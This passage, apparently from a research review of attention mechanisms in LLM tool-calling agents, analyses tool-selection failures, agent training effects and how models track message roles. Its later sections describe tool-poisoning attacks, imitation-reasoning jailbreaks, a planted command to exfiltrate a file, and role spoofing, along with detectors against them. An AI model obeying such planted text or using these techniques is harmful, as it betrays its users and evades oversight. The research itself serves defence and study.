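| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Move definition to the front | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Repeat definition | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
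| Attention bias (δ = 8) | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Attention bias, leaving out the tool's name | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |
| Steering vector | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| Output bias | 59.1% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

In the summary, Chen puts the figure for the prompt edits at no more than 23 per cent. The edits broke about as many choices as they repaired, so accuracy hardly changed. Chen takes the contrast as evidence that the fault is in the readout, not the prompt.

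However, the repairs differ greatly in strength. A bias of 8 multiplies a token's weight by about 3,000 before the softmax rescales the total, so a definition with 1 per cent of a head's attention would end up with 97 per cent. In a separate set of synthetic tasks, boosting a wrong tool's definition cut the average probability of the correct tool to 0.02. An intervention that can make a model name almost any tool will repair most failures, whatever caused them.

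Chen also argues that the attention bias and the steering vector repair largely the same failures, which would point to a single bottleneck. Both methods repaired 86.5 per cent of the failures that at least one of them repaired. But each repaired about 180 of the 198 failures, and two unrelated methods with that success rate would overlap by about 83 per cent by chance.

In a more informative test on the synthetic tasks, Chen applied the bias to one quarter of the layers at a time in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting only the deepest quarter raised the share of correct choices from 81.7 to 99.2 per cent, while boosting all layers raised it to 84.2 per cent. Boosting only the first or second quarter cut the correct tool's average probability from 0.67 to between 0.32 and 0.37.

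Late heads may simply be copying the tool's name from its definition into the answer. When the bias left out the name, it repaired fewer than half as many failures and lowered overall accuracy, which partly supports this explanation. Early layers probably need their normal attention to interpret the request, which would explain why forcing their attention onto one definition does damage.

### A selector based on attention

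Attention can also help to choose a tool when the right answer is unknown. Chen's selector takes the three tools that the model scores highest. If the gap between the top two scores is below the model's median gap, the selector picks whichever of the three receives the most attention from the last prompt token. It can therefore intervene in about half of the tasks.

It raised accuracy over forced scoring by 11.9 points on BFCL, to 89.9 per cent, correcting 128 choices and making 21 correct ones wrong. On Seal-Tools, a second benchmark, it raised accuracy by 14.9 points, to 90.7 per cent. But the same models named the correct tool slightly more often when they wrote freely, in about 93 per cent of BFCL tasks and 92 per cent of Seal-Tools tasks.

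A correct call also needs correct arguments, which BFCL's official metric checks. On that metric, the models got 57.2 per cent of calls right when writing freely and 38.1 per cent with the selector. Forcing the correct name every time gave only 40.9 per cent, because forcing a name disrupts the format in which a model normally writes calls. When Chen put the selector's pick in the prompt as a hint and let the models write the call themselves, they scored 59.0 per cent, but chance could explain the difference from free writing.

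The selector has not yet worked over several turns. Chen tested it on airline bookings from τ-bench, supplying the correct tool at each earlier step so that mistakes could not build up. The selector lowered accuracy by 27 points because attention before the call predicted the correct tool poorly in these longer contexts. The attention bias, which is given the correct tool in advance, still worked and raised that tool's average probability from 0.06 to 0.85.

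### Whether attention explains behaviour

Researchers had argued for years about what attention weights can explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied older networks with one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder, which blends each word's vector with those of the words around it. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They found that neither was consistently true.

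In one negative film review, a recurrent network attended strongly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured words such as "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In simpler networks that did not combine information across words, attention agreed much better with other measures of word importance. On a large set of film reviews, its rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent networks. Transformers also combine information across words, so their attention weights may not show which words determined a prediction either.

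Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that these tests had not shown attention to be useless. They noted, for example, that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example, which does not show that a trained model would produce such weights consistently. A later review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), takes a middle position and treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by intervening, for instance by ablating heads.

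Chen argues that Jain and Wallace's objection does not apply because Chen's experiments manipulated attention instead of just observing it. Jain and Wallace manipulated attention too, so manipulation alone does not answer their objection. But in Chen's experiments, unlike theirs, the models' choices changed. This shows that attention to a definition can determine the choice when the manipulation is large enough.

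The test with a bias of 8 does not show that ordinary differences in attention affect which tool the model chooses. On the synthetic tasks, the correct tool's average lead in attention was only 3 to 4 percentage points, far smaller than the shift such a bias can produce. Attention also fails to explain the model's choice in Chen's main finding, because in four out of five failures it pointed to a tool the model did not choose. Chen acknowledges that the causal role of raw attention remains contested.

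Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, used the same kind of bias with very different results. They directed attention in four small models towards articles, prepositions and punctuation to test whether this would help the models use earlier text. Attention to nearby tokens of this kind rose by 16 to 24 per cent in the models they checked. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, and preliminary runs suggested some harm in Llama 3.2 3B. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

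The two studies are compatible. Their attention biases differed in strength, and a tool's definition contains the name the model has to write, while a comma contains little it can use. Extra attention affects the output only if the output-value circuit then adds something relevant to the residual stream.

### Tracing a call to a poisoned description

An agent usually trusts the tool definitions in its prompt, but outside suppliers often write them. In a tool poisoning attack, a supplier hides an instruction in one tool's description to make the agent misuse a different, legitimate tool. The poisoned tool never has to run, so monitoring the tools that do run may reveal nothing unusual.

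Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, look for such influence in the attention from a finished call back to the descriptions. They average the heads in each layer, combine the layers with the most weight on the middle ones, and remove attention sinks, which they identify as heavily attended tokens whose attention comes evenly from all positions. They then add up the squares of the remaining weights:

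E(source) = Σ a², over all tokens in the call and in the source

Squaring stops many tiny weights from adding up to a strong signal. Ten weights of 0.01 and a single weight of 0.1 have the same sum, but the single weight has ten times the energy. For each tool s that the agent did not call, the detector computes

ratio(s) = E(s) / (E(user's request) + E(called tool))

A high ratio means that an unusual amount of the call's attention goes to a tool that should have been irrelevant. MindGuard calculates the ratio separately for the tool's name and for the arguments, because copied arguments produce much stronger attention and would hide the weaker signal from the choice of tool.

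The team tested seven model configurations on attacks built around real tool servers. Average precision, which is high when a detector catches hijacked calls with few false alarms, was between 94.4 and 99.4 per cent when the harmless examples contained no poisoned descriptions, and between 81.6 and 98.1 per cent when they included poisoned descriptions that the model had ignored. After detecting an attack, MindGuard identified the right tool in at least 95.5 per cent of cases. Without the sink filter, average precision on Qwen3-8B fell by 36 per cent.

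Catching subtler attacks can mean accepting more false alarms. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a threshold of 0.5 caught 95.1 per cent of hijacked calls and falsely flagged 1.9 per cent of calls in clean contexts. But one of two less explicit attacks had a ratio of only 0.38, below this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch that attack but falsely flag 8.2 per cent of clean calls.

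Wang and colleagues state that attention is not strictly causal and that they cannot guarantee detection. They give a formal proof of security, but they define a tool's influence as the attention on its description, so the proof covers only calls with low measured attention. A poisoned description might affect a call in other ways.

They considered relying on selected heads but decided against it because any change to the model, even fine-tuning, could require a new search for the right heads, and an attacker might influence the call through unmonitored heads. These are reasonable engineering arguments, but they don't settle whether specialised heads exist. Some detectors of instructions planted in tool outputs do select individual heads.

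### Reading the choice from hidden states

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* approaches the choice through the residual stream at the last prompt token. For each tool, the team averaged this vector over two or three example requests to get a tool vector t. They read a new request as calling for the tool whose vector is closest in direction, and tried to switch the model from tool a to tool b by adding a difference:

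h ← h + α(t_b − t_a)

With 15 tools and α = 0.7, this made eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters name the target tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool choice in at most 3 of 210 pairs in the three models tested.

Steering at the last layer could work just by raising the score of the target's name. The team therefore compared the tool vectors with a direction built to do only that. At layer 20 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, the difference between tool vectors switched 92 pairs, while the score-raising direction switched 2. At the last layer, the score-raising direction switched more pairs, 136 compared with 119. The tool vectors therefore capture part of the choice before the model turns it into a name.

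Reading the correct tool from a hidden state is weaker evidence, because the state may only reflect the topic of the request. On BFCL, the tool vectors identified the correct tool for 58 to 76 per cent of requests in three instruction-tuned models, while a small text encoder given only the request identified it for 87 per cent. To separate the topic from the choice, the team shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed a model's answer to the same request. When it did, the readout in Gemma 3 4B matched the model's actual answer 172 times and its answer under the other order 75 times. In Qwen3-4B the readout did no better than chance, and in Llama 3.1 8B the difference was too small to pass the team's preset test.

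Chen cites this study as independent evidence that models represent the right tool and fail only at the readout, but the BFCL comparison gives that view little support. The instruction-tuned models wrote the correct tool's name more often than the readout found it, so their hidden states did not reveal a better choice than the one they made.

### Which heads carry the choice

Chen's attention margin cannot identify specialist heads, because it averages over all heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a margin of 0.04 could mean that every head attends slightly more to the correct definition, or that 41 heads attend only to that definition while the rest do not favour it. Chen's results suggest that a model can read a definition without acting on it, but they do not show whether separate heads carry out the two functions.

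*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* uses patching experiments to measure how much each attention head's output affects the score of the tool's name. In Gemma 3 4B, the five strongest of 272 heads accounted for 22 per cent of the summed effect of all heads, and the strongest head had three times the effect of the strongest MLP block. In Qwen3-4B, the five strongest of 1,152 heads accounted for less than 6 per cent, and the strongest head and MLP block had about equal effects. The choice of tool seems to depend on a few heads in Gemma 3 4B but to be spread widely in Qwen3-4B.

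The layers that matter also differ from those Chen's layer test might suggest. Replacing a whole layer's attention output at the last prompt token restored 44 per cent of the gap between two tools' scores in Gemma and 41 per cent in Qwen when the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, but 4 per cent or less when it was the last layer. This patching transfers whatever the heads normally write, while Chen's bias forces them to attend to text containing the tool's name, so the bias may work mainly through late copying heads that matter less in an ordinary choice.

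The patching results do not show which tokens the influential heads attend to. In Gemma, the final position of the prompt attends more to the tools' names in later layers, but the team describes this as a correlation. Computing the attention margin separately for the strongest heads, and then blocking their attention to the definitions, would test whether they select a tool directly from its description or from information that earlier heads have gathered.

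## What training for agent tasks does to attention

Training a model for agent tasks appears to shift its attention from the task description to what it has just observed. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in seven models trained on recorded runs, in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. The task and the observation are both external text, so this is not a shift from reading to continuing the agent's own text. The shift extends across most heads instead of producing a few specialised ones.

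### Acting without a task

Liu and colleagues first tested five existing models in three simulated environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop (an online shop). They took 400 moments from recorded runs and replaced the task with "xxxx". They kept the earlier actions, the latest observation and the available actions the same, and the prompt allowed the model to ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3 per cent of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7 per cent in ScienceWorld and 94.6 per cent in WebShop.

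Models were generally more likely to act when the context suggested a next step. For example, if an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the obvious next step is to put the book there. At such moments in ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of responses, compared with 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Some models noted that the task was missing but acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 WebShop responses, and in 920 of them it noted that it lacked the requirements.

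Liu and colleagues suspect that training encourages this. If the context alone is enough to predict a recorded action, a model can learn to imitate that action without using the task.

### Keeping the old action

To test this, they fine-tuned seven models for 800 steps, separately in each environment. At intervals, they gave each model a recorded situation with a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. For instance, if the agent had originally chosen blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. They replayed all 458 cases in the simulators to check that the recorded action was wrong for the new task and that the agent could still complete it. Source-action persistence is the share of responses that repeat the recorded action.

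The table shows persistence before and after training, along with the share of heads that attended less to the task afterwards:

| Model | ALFWorld, persistence before | ALFWorld, persistence after | ALFWorld, heads with less task attention | WebShop, persistence before | WebShop, persistence after | WebShop, heads with less task attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% | 21.1% | 77.0% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 65.0% |
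| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 14.3% | 78.7% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1% | 15.3% | 76.8% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 18.9% | 72.9% | 6.3% | 14.8% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 42.9% | 76.9% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2% | 37.9% | 65.6% | 2.3% | 17.9% | 47.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 6.0% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 4.9% | 22.9% | 66.8% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. A response in the wrong format counts as not repeating the action, so some of the rise could come from models learning the format. Learning the format is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because persistence also rose in 20 of the 21 combinations between step 20 and step 800.

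Imitation training should make the recorded action more likely under any task, and the measure does not correct for how often the model chooses that action under the original task. It may therefore overstate how far the model ignores the new task. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together. The model then repeated the recorded action in 11.4 per cent of WebShop responses but chose a verified alternative in 77.8 per cent, so the task still strongly influenced its choices there.

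Persistence still rose between step 20 and step 800 when the team trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that began by restating the task. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

### Where the attention went

Liu and colleagues measured attention with 500 fixed pairs of prompts and responses per environment. They ran the same text through every version of a model and calculated

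task attention = Σ aₕ(q, k) / (|Q| · H · |K|)

where aₕ(q, k) is the weight that head h gives to task token k from response position q, |Q| and |K| are the numbers of response positions and task tokens, and H is the number of heads in all layers together. This is the task's attention share divided by its length. Because the text never changes, a fall in this figure is also a fall in the share.

On average, attention to the task fell during training while attention to the current observation rose. Across the 21 combinations, attention to the task fell in a median of 76.9 per cent of heads and 84.4 per cent of layers. Llama 3.2 3B in WebShop was the only combination in which it fell in fewer than half of the heads.

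These counts do not show whether heads that specialised in reading the task lost the most attention, or whether other heads took over. The change may reflect a general tendency to attend to nearer text rather than a response to the task itself, since prompts usually give the task before the latest observation.

The link between attention and behaviour is also weak. Liu and colleagues call it descriptive because they measured the two using different cases and prompt formats. The table also gives reason for caution, since after training in ALFWorld, Ministral 8B had the highest persistence but the smallest share of heads that attended less to the task. In WebShop, persistence fell in Qwen3-4B although most of its heads attended less to the task. These results do not rule out a connection, because a count of heads ignores the size of each change.

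Liu and colleagues also point out that later tokens can carry information about the task, so a model could use the task without attending to it directly. Their claim elsewhere that the attention data directly show reduced reliance on the task is therefore too strong.

Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect, though the team tested it only on Qwen3-4B. After 200 updates, attention moved in the same direction in all three environments, and persistence in WebShop rose from 10.0 to 34.8 per cent. Imitation training had slightly lowered persistence in the same model and environment.

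### A loss that depends on the task

The team's remedy, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), adds a term to the training loss. For each recorded response, it compares the average loss per token under the original task with the loss under a similar but different task:

ρ = loss with the other task / loss with the original task

A high ρ means that the response is much harder to predict when the task is wrong. If ρ falls below its value at the start of training, ρ₀, the model pays a penalty:

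total loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

For instance, if the losses start at 1.2 and 1.0, ρ₀ is 1.2. If training reduces them to 0.33 and 0.30, the model predicts the response better under both tasks, but ρ falls to 1.1 and the penalty is 0.087.

TPNLL raised average success rates on types of task that the models had not trained on, from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6 per cent for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8 to 40.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of the other task affected the result. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 32.3 per cent of runs when the method used similar tasks, 24.7 per cent when it used random ones, and 25.4 per cent with ordinary training.

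Qwen3-8B also had higher task attention and lower persistence after TPNLL than after ordinary training. This is better evidence of a link between task attention and persistence than the decline alone, because both versions learned from the same demonstrations. However, the penalty acts on the model's predictions, so the higher attention could be a by-product. Blocking attention to the task in both versions would show whether the improvement depends on that attention.

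### Reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens

Agent training could also make different parts of a model specialise in different kinds of text that the model writes. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, studied agents that answer questions with a search engine. They separated the tokens the model writes in search queries from those it writes in the rest of its reasoning.

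By masking one kind of token or the other, they trained one version of a model only on its reasoning and another only on its tool calls. They compared these with a version trained on both and with the untrained model. For each question they sampled 50 answers from each version and converted the success rate s into log-odds, z = log(s / (1 − s)). Their full method solves equations for six versions, but two of them cancel out of the term for interference:

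λ = z(both) − z(reasoning only) − z(tool calls only) + z(untrained)

λ is zero if the gains from the two kinds of training simply add up. It was negative for most questions, so Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning and tool use interfere with each other.

A negative λ can have a less harmful cause, because the two kinds of training might teach some of the same things. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent after either kind alone. By the formula, training on both should give 80 per cent, so a result of 70 per cent counts as interference even though it beats either kind alone. Negative values were concentrated on questions that the models already answered well, which fits this explanation too.

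Li and colleagues also found that the gradients from the two kinds of token were nearly at right angles, and they argue that joint training forces a compromise. But following the sum of two such gradients improves both objectives if the step is small enough. Gradients conflict directly only when they point in partly opposite directions.

The strongest evidence comes from using separate weights for tool calls and reasoning. The team's method, DART, freezes the original model and adds two LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights), one active for tool calls and the other for reasoning. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 33.6 to 39.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 39.6 to 42.0 per cent in the 7B version. A single adapter of the same total size did about as well as ordinary joint training, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

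None of this evidence concerns individual heads. Li and colleagues combined the gradients of all parameters into one vector and attached the adapters to every linear layer, including those that compute queries, keys and values. DART therefore lets every head work differently during a tool call, but it does not show that ordinary training makes heads specialise.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESS-RL*, made a finer distinction between the tokens that name an action and those that supply its arguments. The two kinds of token activated different layers most strongly. Sending their gradients to separate parts of the model raised average F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 1.89 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.57 in a 3-billion-parameter one, although scores on some benchmarks fell. These findings again concern layers and other large units.

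### New heads or existing ones

Two studies of reasoning models examine more directly what training does to individual heads, although neither involved agents. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning. To turn reasoning off, the chat template inserts an empty reasoning block before the reply. A few heads that attend to this external text keep the model in non-reasoning mode.

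The team then used reinforcement learning to train the models on mathematics with reasoning turned off. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent, and its activations moved towards those of the reasoning mode. This shift passed through the same heads that read the empty block. When the team restored the original values of the part of the activations that separates the two modes, 75 per cent of the gain disappeared. The training therefore seems to have worked largely by changing the influence of an existing mechanism that reads external text.

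*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning produces a fairly stable set of new reasoning heads, while reinforcement learning keeps adding and dropping heads according to their effect on reward. The final set from reinforcement learning was small and overlapped little with the set from fine-tuning. These heads may be new only in the sense that the model had not relied on them before. Retrieval heads, at least, seem to form mostly during pretraining.

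### Plans that form over many steps

All these measurements cover one response at a time, but an agent's mistakes may start much earlier. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that current methods are poorly suited to such failures. In one of their examples, an agent has to find a footballer's statistics on ESPN's website but goes to Wikipedia. Each later action may make sense for the page the agent is on, so analysing the step where the failure becomes visible could miss its cause.

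The paper identifies three assumptions that agents break. The first is that a few components and positions at one step are responsible for a behaviour. The second is that researchers can compare two runs that differ in only one respect, which is difficult when every action changes the next prompt. The third is that the outcome depends only on the model, but a website can change between visits.

Their case study examines Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step the prompt listed the available actions, yet 32.6 per cent of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. These invalid actions often targeted a search box that did not exist. The team tried many combinations of strengthening attention heads and weakening MLP blocks. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved three MLP blocks. It corrected 8.9 per cent of the invalid actions and spoiled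 2.4 per cent of the valid ones.

Other methods worked better. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted invalid actions with a ROC AUC of 0.80. Steering the model along a probe's direction at the start of the selector, the text that identifies a page element, corrected 85 per cent of invalid actions and spoiled 7 per cent of valid ones. With the action list in a different format, the same vector corrected only 58 per cent. The percentages suggest that each test included only a few dozen invalid actions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

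The results for heads may be poor partly because the team intervened too late, after the heads that matter had already affected the output. The team changed the heads at the point where the model fills in the selector's value, when it has already begun to describe an element. Steering was also much less effective at that point, correcting at most 46 per cent.

Comparing runs proved difficult too. When the team removed the action the model had chosen, the model produced an invalid action in only 38 per cent of cases. By the next step, it chose the same page element in the original and altered runs just 28 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues' task replacements show that cleaner comparisons are possible in a simulator, where researchers can restore an exact state and change only the task. This helps little on a live website, and their test still measures only the next action.

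This web agent carries only text from one step to the next. Its prompt repeats the task and up to three earlier thoughts and actions. An earlier plan can affect the next action only through that text or through the page the agent has reached, and the model has to read both during the current forward pass. Studying one pass can therefore show how a plan influences an action, though the broader objection is right that it cannot explain why the agent adopted the plan.

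*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector value in an earlier action. Corrupting the list of available actions changed the agent's decision only when the list was the sole source of that value, because otherwise the agent could recover it from its own history. A head that appears to specialise in tool output at one step might therefore read the agent's earlier actions at another.

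Earlier results in agents are mixed. A few retrieval heads mattered a great deal to agents using stored records in ALFWorld, but Chen's tool selector and the tool-call vector in Qwen3-8B both worked less well over many turns.

Researchers have begun to measure whole runs. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) tracks each layer's contribution through complete runs in research, coding and table tasks, and finds that the use of depth changes as a run proceeds. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly on the same questions and compared its internal states at the fourth step. The more similar the states were, the less the complete runs varied, with a correlation of −0.35. Similarity at that step therefore accounts for only about 12 per cent of the differences in how much the runs varied. The measure can show whether an agent has settled on a course, but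 not whether the course is right.

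## How models track who wrote each part of the context

A head can treat tool output differently from the model's own text only if something marks the difference. The word "Paris" enters the network as the same vector whether a user typed it, a tool returned it or the model wrote it. The chat template marks where each message begins and ends, but the tokens in between carry no label. Information about their source has to come from the nearest marker, which heads in earlier layers can copy forward, or from clues in the wording. Models use both sources of information, and an attacker can imitate either.

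### Recognising their own text

Post-trained models, which have gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, predict more confidently when they continue their own writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p, over all tokens in the vocabulary

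Llama 3.1 70B's predictions had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages without a chat template. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats when two tokens have half each.

In that comparison, the texts differed in format and subject as well as authorship. The researchers therefore had five models answer the same 20 questions. Each model then read all the answers, placed where its own reply would go. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The pretrained version of Llama showed no such gap on the same texts, so Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict.

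The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. In OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released copies from each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning produced the effect only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies then extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no template. Recognition therefore depended on the template's marker at first and later became partly independent of it.

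To separate authorship from format, G. and Lindsey had one model read conversations in the same chat format, with the assistant's turns written either by that model or by Qwen2.5-3B. They grouped tokens by entropy and by surprise (how improbable each token was under the model's previous prediction) and averaged the activations in each group. The directions that encoded these quantities for the model's own text were nearly at right angles to those for Qwen's text. Because the chat markers were identical, something else in the residual stream must distinguish the two, and later heads could use it. This signal may reflect style or quality rather than authorship, because replies from a much smaller model also differ in those ways.

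Part of the effect may need no notion of authorship at all. A model's own text rarely surprises it, and low surprise makes the next prediction more confident. The researchers added single tokens of varying probability to fixed contexts and fitted

relative change in entropy ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

where S is the surprise of the added token and H the entropy before it. The value of a was similar before and after post-training. β was close to zero outside the chat format but strongly negative within it, so in a chat the model became more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for high surprise raised entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it, which shows that the link is causal. By this cue, a tool reply that the model could easily predict would resemble its own writing. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, in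 which the two kinds of text alternate.

Llama 3.1 70B can also report whether someone else wrote the start of its answer, but it uses a different mechanism. The researchers asked the model to write about any topic in a field, such as any food, and supplied an opening about a particular one. The model then judged whether it had written the opening itself. Replacing the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from a request for that particular topic lowered the probability that the model reported a supplied opening. The probability fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of five fields, and to 0.16 in the fifth.

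In a companion test, the replacement still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. Later heads must therefore have attended to the user's tokens at that point and retrieved the model's plan for its reply from them. A head that attends to a user's message may thus be retrieving information that the model itself computed.

Researchers at Anthropic have suggested that models use different heads to retrieve text and to retrieve "thoughts", meaning concepts active in the network that the text does not mention. They inserted the vector for an unrelated word while Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence, and the model could sometimes both name the word and repeat the sentence exactly. The heads might be in different layers, or in the same layers but sensitive to different directions. The researchers did not identify any such heads, so this remains a hypothesis. The distinction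 between text and thoughts also differs from the distinction between external tokens and the model's own, since an agent's written reasoning is text too.

### When style overrides the marker

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer a text's role mainly from how it sounds. They call the resulting errors role confusion and measure them with role probes.

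A probe trained on ordinary conversations could not separate style from markers, because user messages sound like user messages and also sit between user markers. The team therefore took 250 passages of web text and placed each one in five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The wording was the same in every role, so the probe had to learn what the markers alone do to the activations. It assigns each token a probability for every role, and the team calls the probability of the user role

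Userness(t) = P(user | activation at token t)

The probes also worked on real conversations, which they had not been trained on. In a chat about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85 per cent for the reasoning role, while the user's text scored 3 per cent. But the reasoning still scored 83 per cent after the team removed every marker, and 85 per cent after they put the whole conversation inside one user message.

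They then took user messages from 200 conversations and compared their scores in the correct role with their scores inside a tool's output. "Toolness" is the probability of the tool role:

| Model | Userness in a user message | Userness in tool output | Toolness in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
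| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries do not exist in the models' internal representations is too strong. The tool marker raised Toolness by 6 to 15 percentage points, so it had some effect on those representations, and the activations may hold more information about markers in directions that these probes do not measure. The table shows that style and markers affect some of the same directions, and that style has the larger effect on them.

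Models also use position to infer who wrote a piece of text. The estimated probability that text had the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the context, and inserting more system markers did not restore it. A head that seems to favour the system prompt could therefore be responding to early text in general. This is possible even if the head responds to the model's internal estimate of role and not directly to distance, because that estimate varies with position.

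### Perceived role and successful attacks

The probe scores also predict which attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues added imitations of a model's private reasoning to harmful requests. Rewriting the imitations in a plainer style, with the same argument, cut the attack success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitations scored 79 per cent for the reasoning role, compared with 68 per cent for the model's genuine reasoning and 29 per cent for the plainer versions. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9 per cent in the lowest-scoring group to 90 per cent in the highest.

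In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The team kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which declared who was speaking. They averaged Userness over the command's tokens, excluding the framing. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted whether the agent obeyed after the team controlled for the role that each framing declared.

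Keeping the command fixed rules out its wording as the explanation. It does not show that perceived role makes the agent obey, because a framing could affect Userness and obedience by separate routes. The team changed only the text, so adding or removing the Userness direction in the model's activations would be a more direct test.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, independently tested the role probes on two newer models, adapting them to measure resemblance to the system role. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts. The probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with a ROC AUC of 0.822 in Qwen3.6-35B and 0.802 in Gemma 4 26B. For failed attacks, the figures were 0.631 and 0.757. Perceived role is therefore more closely tied to whether the model obeys an instruction than to whether one is present, though only slightly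 so in Gemma. A method based on heads that shift attention towards planted instructions separated successful attacks better in both models.

### A circuit that would solve the problem

These errors are surprising because the task is easy. Software inserts a template's special tokens directly and encodes any text that imitates them as ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always identify the source of a message by finding the latest special token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can do this.

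In their construction, the first head attends to the preceding token. At each role name, it records whether a real opening marker or an imitation comes just before. The second head, which runs while the model writes its reply, scores every earlier position j and attends almost entirely to the highest:

score(j) = κj + β(nameⱼ + realⱼ + η · fakeⱼ)

Here name is 1 for the words "user" and "tool" and 0 otherwise, and real and fake hold the first head's results. The term κj favours recent positions, but β is large enough that recency never outweighs a marker. The word "user" scores β in the middle of a web page and 2β after a real marker, so the second head finds the latest genuine role name. The two steps resemble those of an induction head.

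The parameter η sets how much weight the circuit gives to imitation role markers. When η is 0, the circuit ignores imitations and always identifies the role correctly. When η is 1, it gives them the same weight as real markers, so an attacker can supply a false role. In conversations without imitations, "fake" is 0 everywhere and both settings produce exactly the same output, so training on such conversations does not favour the safe setting.

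The proof shows that such a circuit can exist, but Edelman and colleagues do not claim to have found it in a large model. Their tests suggest that models rely on less dependable rules. They asked models whether a message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that the wording pointed to the wrong role. In the other, they filled messages with random web text and added imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong on the first version but failed on the second, while GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading wording than with imitation markers. The results changed with the phrasing of the question, so they give only a rough idea of how much each model relies on each cue.

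### Impersonating the user

An attack that combines both cues can make a tool's output pass for a user's message, which Edelman and colleagues call role spoofing. They tested it on office tasks from AgentDojo. Some models refuse certain tasks whoever asks, so the team compared how often a model carried out a task planted in a tool's output with how often it did so when the real user asked:

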